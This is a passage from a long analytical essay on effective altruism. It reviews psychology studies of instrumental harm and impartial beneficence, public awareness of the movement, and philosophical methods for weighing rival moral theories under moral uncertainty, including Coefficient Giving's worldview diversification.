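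The simplest explanation for the rest is that philosophers know utilitarian theory. Someone who believes only outcomes matter has to accept both attitudes, however she feels about them. Years spent in the subject made no detectable difference to the philosophers' scores, so the theory may attract people who already lean towards both attitudes rather than slowly change their minds. But even the graduate students had probably met utilitarianism as undergraduates, so the study can't rule out that learning about it changed their attitudes.

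In this respect effective altruists look more like the philosophers than like the public. In Law and colleagues' sample, they scored 0.96 standard deviations above average on instrumental harm. With the public's correlation of 0.14, we would expect that score only from a group almost seven standard deviations above average in impartial beneficence, and no real group is close to that. With the philosophers' correlation of 0.75, about 1.3 would be enough. Equal concern alone therefore seems a poor explanation of the effective altruists' score. A better one is that many of them have adopted a theory that combines equal concern with willingness to harm, or that the movement attracts people who already hold both attitudes.

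Sex probably explains little of the difference of 1.18 between the effective altruists and the organ donors. The effective altruists in the sample were mostly men and the organ donors mostly women, and men may be slightly more willing to accept instrumental harm. But the gap between men and women in Kahane's sample was only about 0.2 standard deviations, too small to account for much of the difference even if one group had been all men and the other all women, and it may have been due to chance.

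Law and colleagues also warn that some effective altruists may have agreed with the statements to show that they are consistent consequentialists, with no intention of acting on them. The statements describe drastic emergencies, so someone who believes in side constraints but thinks they give way in a catastrophe could agree that it is permissible to torture one person to save hundreds, and still be incapable of stealing from a customer. It is more worrying that effective altruists also placed less value than ordinary adults on property rights and on reciprocity, the returning of favours. Both apply in everyday life, and respect for property is one of the ordinary reasons not to take other people's deposits.

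Effective altruists do much better on generosity. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, report that effective altruists in the same samples said they gave away 15.6 per cent of their income on average, compared with 10.5 per cent for the organ donors and 3.7 per cent for ordinary adults. Effective altruists also reported more volunteering than ordinary adults, and about as much as the organ donors. The data are self-reported, and giving varied very widely among effective altruists.

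Effective altruists tended to score higher than ordinary adults on reasoning, and organ donors tended to score higher on empathy. Both abilities independently predicted more impartial and effective giving, and people who had both were often the most willing to help wherever it did most good. The effective altruists' higher reasoning scores therefore don't confirm the familiar picture of the movement as clever and cold. These findings are all correlations, so they don't establish that training someone in either ability would make her more generous.

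As Law and colleagues had predicted, people who valued family loyalty more tended to be less favourable towards helping distant strangers effectively. But people who valued loyalty to their wider group more unexpectedly tended to be more favourable towards it, in all three groups studied. The researchers suggest that some people may think of humanity, or of everyone in need, as their group. That would complicate the Pentagon's contrast between Americanism and effective altruism, though a questionnaire about group loyalty doesn't show which group each person had in mind.

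### Passing over a cousin

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, asked people to judge characters who did small favours for others, such as helping someone move into a new apartment. The person who needed help was either a stranger or a distant relative, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes a ‘Good Samaritan’ Good?*

When only one person needed help, participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. When a stranger and a relative both needed help and the character could help only one, participants thought less of the person who chose the stranger. They also judged it worse to neglect a relative than to neglect a stranger. These judgments fit together if people think we owe help to relatives, so that helping them earns little credit and helping a stranger instead breaks an obligation.

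Participants didn't apply this rule in a further experiment, where the characters held roles that require impartiality. They preferred characters who put the stranger first. Most people accept that a judge or a hiring manager must ignore family ties. Effective altruists want donors to do the same with money they have set aside for charity, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would expect this of donors.

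*Biased benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021) tested in four studies how people judge someone who passes over those close to them in order to do more good, as effective altruists do. People found it less morally acceptable to help socially distant people when this meant not helping someone closer, even though the distant people stood to gain more. They also expected the helper to have worse relationships, and were then less willing to cooperate with that person. The effect remained when physical distance was the same for everyone, so it depended on the relationship. In an earlier draft of the paper (2019), people generally approved of helping both close and distant people when no trade-off was involved, so donors who do good at no one else's expense face much less disapproval.

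"Less acceptable" is weaker than "wrong", and even a large majority could be mistaken about what we owe strangers. There is also reason for caution because the participants in such studies all benefit when their friends and relatives favour them, and none is likely to be a child in Malawi. In Lange's society of three, A and B would probably approve of a rule that lets them help each other first, but C might not.

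The findings are still relevant to what people owe each other. Some special obligations depend on shared expectations, much as promises do. If my cousin has good reason to count on me because anyone in our society would in her place, then letting her down is a breach even if I never agreed to anything. A consequentialist also has to count other people's reactions, including lost friendship and cooperation, against giving money to strangers. These losses are unlikely to change the answer when a child's life is at stake, but they could easily do so when the stranger would gain only slightly more than the cousin.

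### Friends, spouses and leaders

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett and colleagues (2018) studied whom people would want in their lives. In four studies with 2,086 participants, they compared reactions to people who judged actions by their outcomes with reactions to people who didn't. In one dilemma, a person had to choose between spending a day with their lonely mother and spending it building houses for the poor.

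When the dilemma involved instrumental harm, participants judged the person who refused to harm anyone to be more moral and trustworthy, preferred them for a range of social roles, and entrusted them with more money in an economic game. When the dilemma involved impartial beneficence, the preference for the person who favoured those close to them was weaker and depended on the role. Participants preferred such a person as a friend or spouse, but had no such preference when choosing a political leader.

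Self-interest could explain much of this pattern. I want my wife to put me first, but a president who favours people close to him is unlikely to favour me. The pattern also fits the moral view that friends and spouses have special obligations, while public officials should treat people equally. McManus's experiment on impartial roles also supports this view, but the preferences remain compatible with either explanation.

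Three years later Everett and a large international team tested trust in leaders during the Covid-19 pandemic. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021, had 23,929 participants in 22 countries on six continents. Some read about leaders who accepted or rejected harming some people to benefit more people, for example by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Others read about leaders who wanted either to send scarce supplies wherever they would do the most good or to keep them for their own citizens. Participants rated how much they trusted each leader, or voted on which of two leaders should take charge of a charitable donation, knowing the winner could keep the money.

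On both measures, accepting instrumental harm reduced trust in leaders and impartial beneficence increased it. This is about the clearest evidence that the public views the two attitudes differently. It also counts against the assumption behind the memo's phrase "foreigners over citizens", that voters will naturally distrust anyone who weighs foreigners equally. But the leaders were imaginary, and participants who admired one for sending medicine abroad didn't have to go without any themselves. Plenty of real voters have chosen politicians who promised to put their own country first. People can also trust a leader to be honest and unselfish and still want the medicine kept at home.

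People's fears about impartial friends may also be exaggerated. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, compared the close relationships of people known for real acts of impartial altruism with those of ordinary adults. Most people expect such altruists to make worse partners, but the altruists' partners did not report worse relationships. The partners were similarly altruistic, which may be part of the explanation, because a generous spouse is less likely to resent generosity.

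The result is reassuring about people who donate organs to strangers, the kind of altruist this research group usually studies. It doesn't necessarily apply to effective altruists, who, unlike the donors, reported less concern for friends and family than ordinary adults did. No one appears to have asked effective altruists' spouses for their views.

Impartial people in the general public don't seem cold. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 1,716 Americans in *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*. Those who agreed more with impartial beneficence expected people to show more care overall, with smaller differences between close and distant relationships. The same pattern appeared in how much they blamed people who failed to care and how guilty they said they would feel for failing themselves. So their concern for strangers didn't simply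 replace concern for friends.

People admire equal empathy more than equal spending, perhaps because money and time are limited. *Against Empathy Bias* reports two online studies with 604 participants, who judged equal empathy for everyone to be morally better than empathy that favoured some people over others. A man can feel as much for strangers as for his brother without taking anything from his brother, but if he sends the strangers his brother's rent money, his brother loses it. Participants in the studies of Law, Campbell and Gaesser disliked this kind of choice.

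### What the public thinks of the movement

Few Americans knew enough about effective altruism to have an opinion of it before it became an issue in national politics. According to Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, 12 per cent said they had heard of effective altruism. After checking whether people could show any understanding of it, the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent really had. People often claim to recognise a term because they know the words in it. In the same research programme, 8 per cent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

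This makes approval ratings hard to interpret. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that, after the collapse of FTX, YouGov found that 81 per cent of those who said they had heard of effective altruism approved of it. Rethink Priorities' own surveys gave a broadly similar picture. But if 12 per cent claim to know the movement and at most 2 per cent do, then at least five in six of those who claim to know it are reacting mainly to its name, which describes something few people oppose. The people who do know it are too few to measure well, since a sample of 5,600 would include only between 56 and 112 of them.

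In October 2026 Singer cited an article in *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. The magazine had put effective altruism on its cover as "this century's biggest idea". Singer contrasted this support with President Trump's net approval rating of minus 26 points among Americans. The comparison favors the movement, because nearly every American has an opinion about Trump, while people who have learned the tenets of effective altruism are more likely than others to have found them attractive. The White House memo and the publicity that followed have probably made the movement better known since the 2025 survey, and people who have learned of it since may be less friendly.

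Majority support wouldn't show that the movement's weighting is correct, just as the 60 per cent vote against horse meat didn't show that eating it is wrong. It would matter more for how governments should act, since a democracy needs its citizens' consent to spend their taxes on foreigners, while a private donor doesn't need the public's consent to give.

Support for the general idea also doesn't extend to everything effective altruists fund. In an earlier survey, conducted between July and September 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 4,890 American adults about ten causes. Respondents rated cancer research and mental health highest, both for importance and for support for donations, ahead of several causes that advocates of effective giving often recommend. Those two causes are familiar to most Americans, who are far more likely to know someone with cancer than someone with malaria.

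## How should someone weigh rival moralities when unsure which is right?

Someone can find the case for impartiality convincing and still suspect that its critics are right that she owes her own daughter more than a stranger. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or pay for four bednets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do and still be unsure whether eating out is permissible, because she isn't sure how much she owes to distant strangers.

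MacAskill and colleagues argue that effective altruists can take rival moralities seriously without adopting them, by giving each one influence in proportion to their credence, or degree of confidence, in it. Suppose a person is fairly sure that everybody's wellbeing matters equally. She should still allow some chance that her family's matters more, and she has almost no reason to think that it matters less. She should therefore give her family some extra weight, though less than someone convinced that family matters more would. MacAskill and colleagues make the same argument for giving priority to the worst off, and for valuing great works of art apart from anyone's enjoyment of them.

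Moral uncertainty also supports side constraints, since even a committed utilitarian should allow some chance that stealing is wrong whatever it achieves. How strongly it supports them depends on how she combines the rival views.

### Following a favourite theory

In the earlier example, a father could spend $50,000 on his daughter's operation or donate it and save ten other children. Suppose he has a credence of 0.6 in an impartial view, on which donating is worth 10 and the operation 1, and a credence of 0.4 in a family-first view, on which the operation is worth 30 and donating is worth nothing while his daughter needs the money.

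The simplest method is for the father to follow the theory he finds most convincing, which here means donating. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this method gives consistent choices over time and avoids comparing values across theories. But its result depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose the father notices that his impartial view has two versions, which differ only over whether insects count, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The family-first view then becomes his favourite, and he must pay for the operation, although he is as confident in impartiality as before.

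Gustafsson and Torpman propose to count two theories as one only if a person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that hardly anyone would then have much confidence in any single theory. Someone might have a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and divide the other 0.98 equally among 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism. Utilitarianism would then be the theory she finds most likely, even though she is almost certain it is false.

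She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right, regardless of how many theories support it. This solves the counting problem but ignores how much is at stake, so a 51 per cent chance that an act is slightly better would outweigh a 49 per cent chance that it is a terrible wrong.

### Multiplying confidence by stakes

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. One multiplies it by one's credence in the theory and adds up the results:

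Donate: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Operation: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.6

The father should pay for the operation, even though he thinks the impartial view is more likely to be true. The method treats moral doubt like factual doubt, and the book defends this with the example of a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it's wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure what chickens experience or which experiences make something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which kind of doubt she has before deciding whether to eat the chicken.

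The method also gives people who are confident that family comes first a reason to donate. The book puts the cost of saving a life at $3,200, based on GiveWell's figures at the time. The three philosophers think most people would agree that someone in a rich country should pay that much to give a drowning child even a one-in-ten chance of living. If so, failing to give when Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving needlessly when he is wrong, so anyone with a credence of at least 0.1 in his conclusion should give. They are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance, so a person with a credence below 0.01 may be free to keep the money.

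If $50,000 would save a million lives, donating scores 600,000 and the operation still scores 12.6. A million is modest by longtermist standards, since Greaves and MacAskill's middle estimate of the future population implies 500 million. The father would have to let his daughter die even if his credence in the impartial view were only one in 30,000. This resembles fanaticism about tiny probabilities, except that here the tiny probability is the chance that a morality is true.

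Large expected benefits outweigh side constraints just as easily. A woman might have a credence of 0.9 in adding up benefits and 0.1 in a view on which theft is as bad as letting a thousand people die. On the smallest longtermist estimate, $1 million stolen for AI safety would save a million lives. The theft's expected benefit is then 900,000 lives saved, and its expected wrong is equivalent to letting 100 people die. Hedging this way would stop her from stealing for a small benefit, but not when she believes the benefit is enormous, as Bankman-Fried may have done.

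### Is there a common unit?

Comparing 12.6 with 6 also assumes that a point on the impartial view is worth the same as a point on the family-first view. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who used to favour her family and now suspects that everyone counts equally. She might think that everyone matters as much as she thought strangers did, or as much as she thought her family did. The father's scores use the lower standard. On the higher one, each child counts for 30, so the impartial view gives 300 to donating and 30 to the operation. The expected scores become 180 for donating and 30 for the operation. This reverses the answer, although neither his confidence in each view nor either view's ranking of the options has changed.

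The book suggests choosing between these scales by asking what changed her mind. The lower scale makes sense if she was attracted by the simplicity of impartiality, and the higher one if she was struck by how arbitrary it is who our relatives are. This is ingenious, but it is hard to believe that a girl's life should depend on which argument her father found more persuasive.

Some pairs of theories may have no common unit. One can then rescale them so that each theory's influence depends only on one's credence in it. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. But an absolutist theory that sorts acts only into permitted and forbidden puts every lie at the bottom of its range, whereas utilitarianism reserves the bottom for outcomes like billions of lives in agony. Under Lockhart's rule, a person with one per cent credence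 in absolutism should therefore not lie to a murderer to save her family.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to rescale each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread around their average. With only two options, this turns the father's scores on the impartial view into +1 for donating and −1 for the operation, and the family-first scores into −1 and +1. Weighted by his credence in each view, donating gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the operation gets −0.2. The result is the same if donating saves a million people, because credence now decides the outcome regardless of the stakes. Rescaling keeps enormous numbers from dominating the father's decision, but the 30 points for saving his daughter no longer affect it either.

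He could keep some sensitivity to stakes by measuring the variance over every decision he might ever face. Saving a daughter would then count heavily, because it is one of the most important things a parent can do on the family-first view. But nobody can list all those decisions, and with a shorter list the answer can depend on which options are included. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine Abdullah, a grantmaker who isn't sure whether animals count. He can fund cash for poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, or control of a disease that harms people and some animals. On their scores, if he is equally confident in both views, equalising the variance favours disease control. Then someone applies for a grant to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals in search of a migraine treatment. Abdullah would never fund this,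 but including it in the calculation changes the variance enough to make cash the winner. He can avoid this problem by leaving out any option that is worse than another on both views.

### Bargaining between moral views

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) sketched a different approach, which *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) worked out in more detail. You imagine a parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises. They believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, you choose the option with the most votes, so an option that almost nobody supports can't win by luck.

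Newberry and Ord illustrate the methods with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a view that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in a rule against eating pork whatever the consequences. Under her favourite theory, she should choose the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, with a total credence of 0.5. In a parliament with seats shared out by credence, the delegates would probably settle on the curry, since few of them want it most but none strongly objects to it. The rule against pork gets a fifth of the seats, though a welfarist calculation would give it no weight.

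Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula from bargaining theory, the Nash solution. For each theory, one takes the gain over what would happen if the talks failed and raises it to the power of one's credence, then multiplies the results together. Suppose the father has $50,000 that he can divide freely, each dollar does as much good as the last, and failure would give each side its worst result. If a share *s* goes to charity, the product to maximise is

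*s*⁰·⁶ × (1 − *s*)⁰·⁴

which is highest when *s* is 0.6. He gives $30,000 to charity and keeps $20,000 for his family. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a similar approach, in which each theory controls a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in it.

But $20,000 won't buy the operation. The formula treats a 40 per cent chance of all the money as equal to 40 per cent of it, so the father could instead draw lots for the full amount. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin, and a father would surely find that monstrous. The methods compare as follows.

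| Method | If $50,000 saves ten children | If it saves a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Donate | Donate |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Operation, 12.6 to 6 | Donate, 600,000 to 12.6 |
| Rescaling to equal variance | Donate, 0.2 to −0.2 | Donate, 0.2 to −0.2 |
| Nash bargaining | 60 per cent chance of donating | 60 per cent chance of donating |

Bargaining works much better when it covers several decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is Jenny, who is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on preventing human extinction or on helping local homeless people. The spending decision matters far more under total utilitarianism, and the killing decision far more under common-sense morality. If she treats the decisions separately, the bargaining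 formula has her toss a coin for each, including whether to kill. If she treats them together, she funds work against extinction and kills nobody, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both views.

Many effective altruists live by a similar bargain, spending an altruistic budget impartially and following ordinary duties in private life. The father might reach one too if he bargained over his whole life, because the family-first delegates would presumably give up many smaller comforts to secure the operation. But nobody can plan every decision in advance, and the result depends on how many decisions one bargains over at once. Bargaining over them one at a time can also produce cycles, in which the delegates prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such reasons, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness in 2019. Their later published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic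 Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open whether bargaining is better or worse than maximising expected choiceworthiness with rescaled theories.

### Duties that allow no trade-off

Some people believe that certain acts are wrong however much good they do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a view that forbids all lying. If we treat breaking an absolute ban as infinitely bad, then even a 1% chance of breaking one is infinitely bad, and Doug must let ten people die because of a view he thinks is almost certainly false. He should also allow some tiny chance that letting them die is absolutely wrong. Both options are then infinitely bad, and the calculation gives no answer.

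The book's main reply is that infinities cause the same problem when people are unsure about facts, since nobody can completely rule out that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. The book concedes that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution there. It also suggests that an absolute ban may only rank acts, without implying how much worse one is than another. Doug could then give each option points for its place in each theory's ranking, and the ban's one per cent would have little influence. This makes the calculation work, but only by removing what made the ban absolute. Someone who believes that God has forbidden blood transfusions doesn't think of the ban as a few points in favour of refusing.

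Moral views on which different people's wellbeing can't be compared cause a similar problem. Suppose you have a credence of 0.0001 in such a view. Curing one stranger's headache could be worth any amount on that view, so it might seem that no calculation could tell you to save a hundred lives instead. Rescaling by variance solves this particular problem by giving the view a fixed and very small weight.

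### Dividing a billion dollars

The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, practises something like a moral parliament. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky observed that some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they are at least 1 to 10 per cent as important. Depending on that figure, someone who adds up benefits on one scale would spend either nearly everything or nothing on chickens. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), Karnofsky proposed dividing the money into "buckets" for different worldviews, with sizes that would depend partly on credence in each worldview, partly on the value at stake and partly on "fairness agreements".

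Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals. Coefficient Giving doesn't compare them on a single scale. It generally divides money between them according to how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

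Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, less than a sixth of the total. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the movement's forum, reports that Coefficient Giving had committed $175 million to GiveWell for 2026, on top of about $1 billion over the years. Some shifts between causes reflect changing opportunities rather than moral views. The AI safety grants, for example, grew partly because better models had made safety experiments more practical.

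Diversifying also makes sense without moral uncertainty. Each cause has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a funder that put $1 billion a year into one cause would soon be paying for mediocre projects there while missing very good ones elsewhere. A donor with $1,000 doesn't have this problem, and Coefficient Giving agrees that small donors may do better to pick one area. It also acknowledges two arguments against its own policy of diversifying. An investor who knew which stock would do best wouldn't diversify, and charities can take bigger risks than investors because philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt. But some organisations lost their funding when FTX collapsed, which suggests that philanthropy may carry a comparable risk.

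None of the four worldviews gives special standing to family, country or the sacred. The division mostly reflects disagreements among effective altruists, and their outside critics have little say in it. It also gives great influence to one organisation's judgment of what is credible. According to the forum post, Coefficient Giving gives substantially more to AI safety than any other funder, at least ten times as much in almost all cases, and is widely estimated to be the largest funder of work against factory farming.

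Rethink Priorities, which produced the welfare estimate for shrimp, offers a moral parliament as an online tool. Users choose how many delegates each worldview gets and compare how different voting and bargaining rules would divide a charitable budget. They can include moralities that Coefficient Giving leaves out, but must express each one as ratings for charitable projects, which is easy for a utilitarian and much harder for someone whose main duty is to look after her mother.

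### Does the method assume that morality is weighing?

Someone who believes some duties are absolute might object that this method rules out her view from the start. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume that every moral theory ranks options by the strength of the reasons for choosing them. A father who thinks he simply must save his daughter doesn't give saving her a score of, say, 30. If he accepts such a score, someone can always describe a case where another option scores higher.

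The charge is fair against maximising expected choiceworthiness, but less so against the parliament, where the number of seats depends only on credence. But even the bargaining formula requires each theory to rank every option consistently, including gambles. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that some theories don't, and say they don't know how to include them. This requirement excludes some important rivals of effective altruism. Views that would free Scanlon's Jones from the transmitter room while still letting numbers count when the losses are similar tend to rank options in cycles, which leaves the formula no consistent ranking to use.

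Coefficient Giving partly agrees with the critics, since it says of rival worldviews that "They disagree on what kind of thing matters at all." It concludes that one should divide the money among them without a common scale. But dividing money by credibility still treats each morality as a claim to a share of the budget, whereas someone who believes in a side constraint against stealing wants none of the money to be stolen.

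Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, doubt that uncertainty about morality changes what we ought to do. They think a person should do what is actually right, whatever she believes about morality. Suppose a slaveholder in 1800 was 95 per cent sure that slavery was permissible and would lose his fortune by freeing anyone. With the wrong scores, keeping his slaves could come out as the method's best option. Its defenders can reply that an option may be "appropriate" given someone's beliefs and still be wrong, just as a doctor may reasonably prescribe a drug that turns out to harm the patient. But most of us blame the slaveholder for his beliefs in a way that we don't blame the doctor.

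People who reject the method still have to act when they are unsure. If they refuse to assign any weights, they will probably follow whichever morality they find most convincing, which is the favourite-theory method. For the father in the example, that means letting his daughter die because he is 60 per cent confident in impartiality. If he is surer that he must save her than he is of any theory, he could reasonably decide that 60 per cent was too high.
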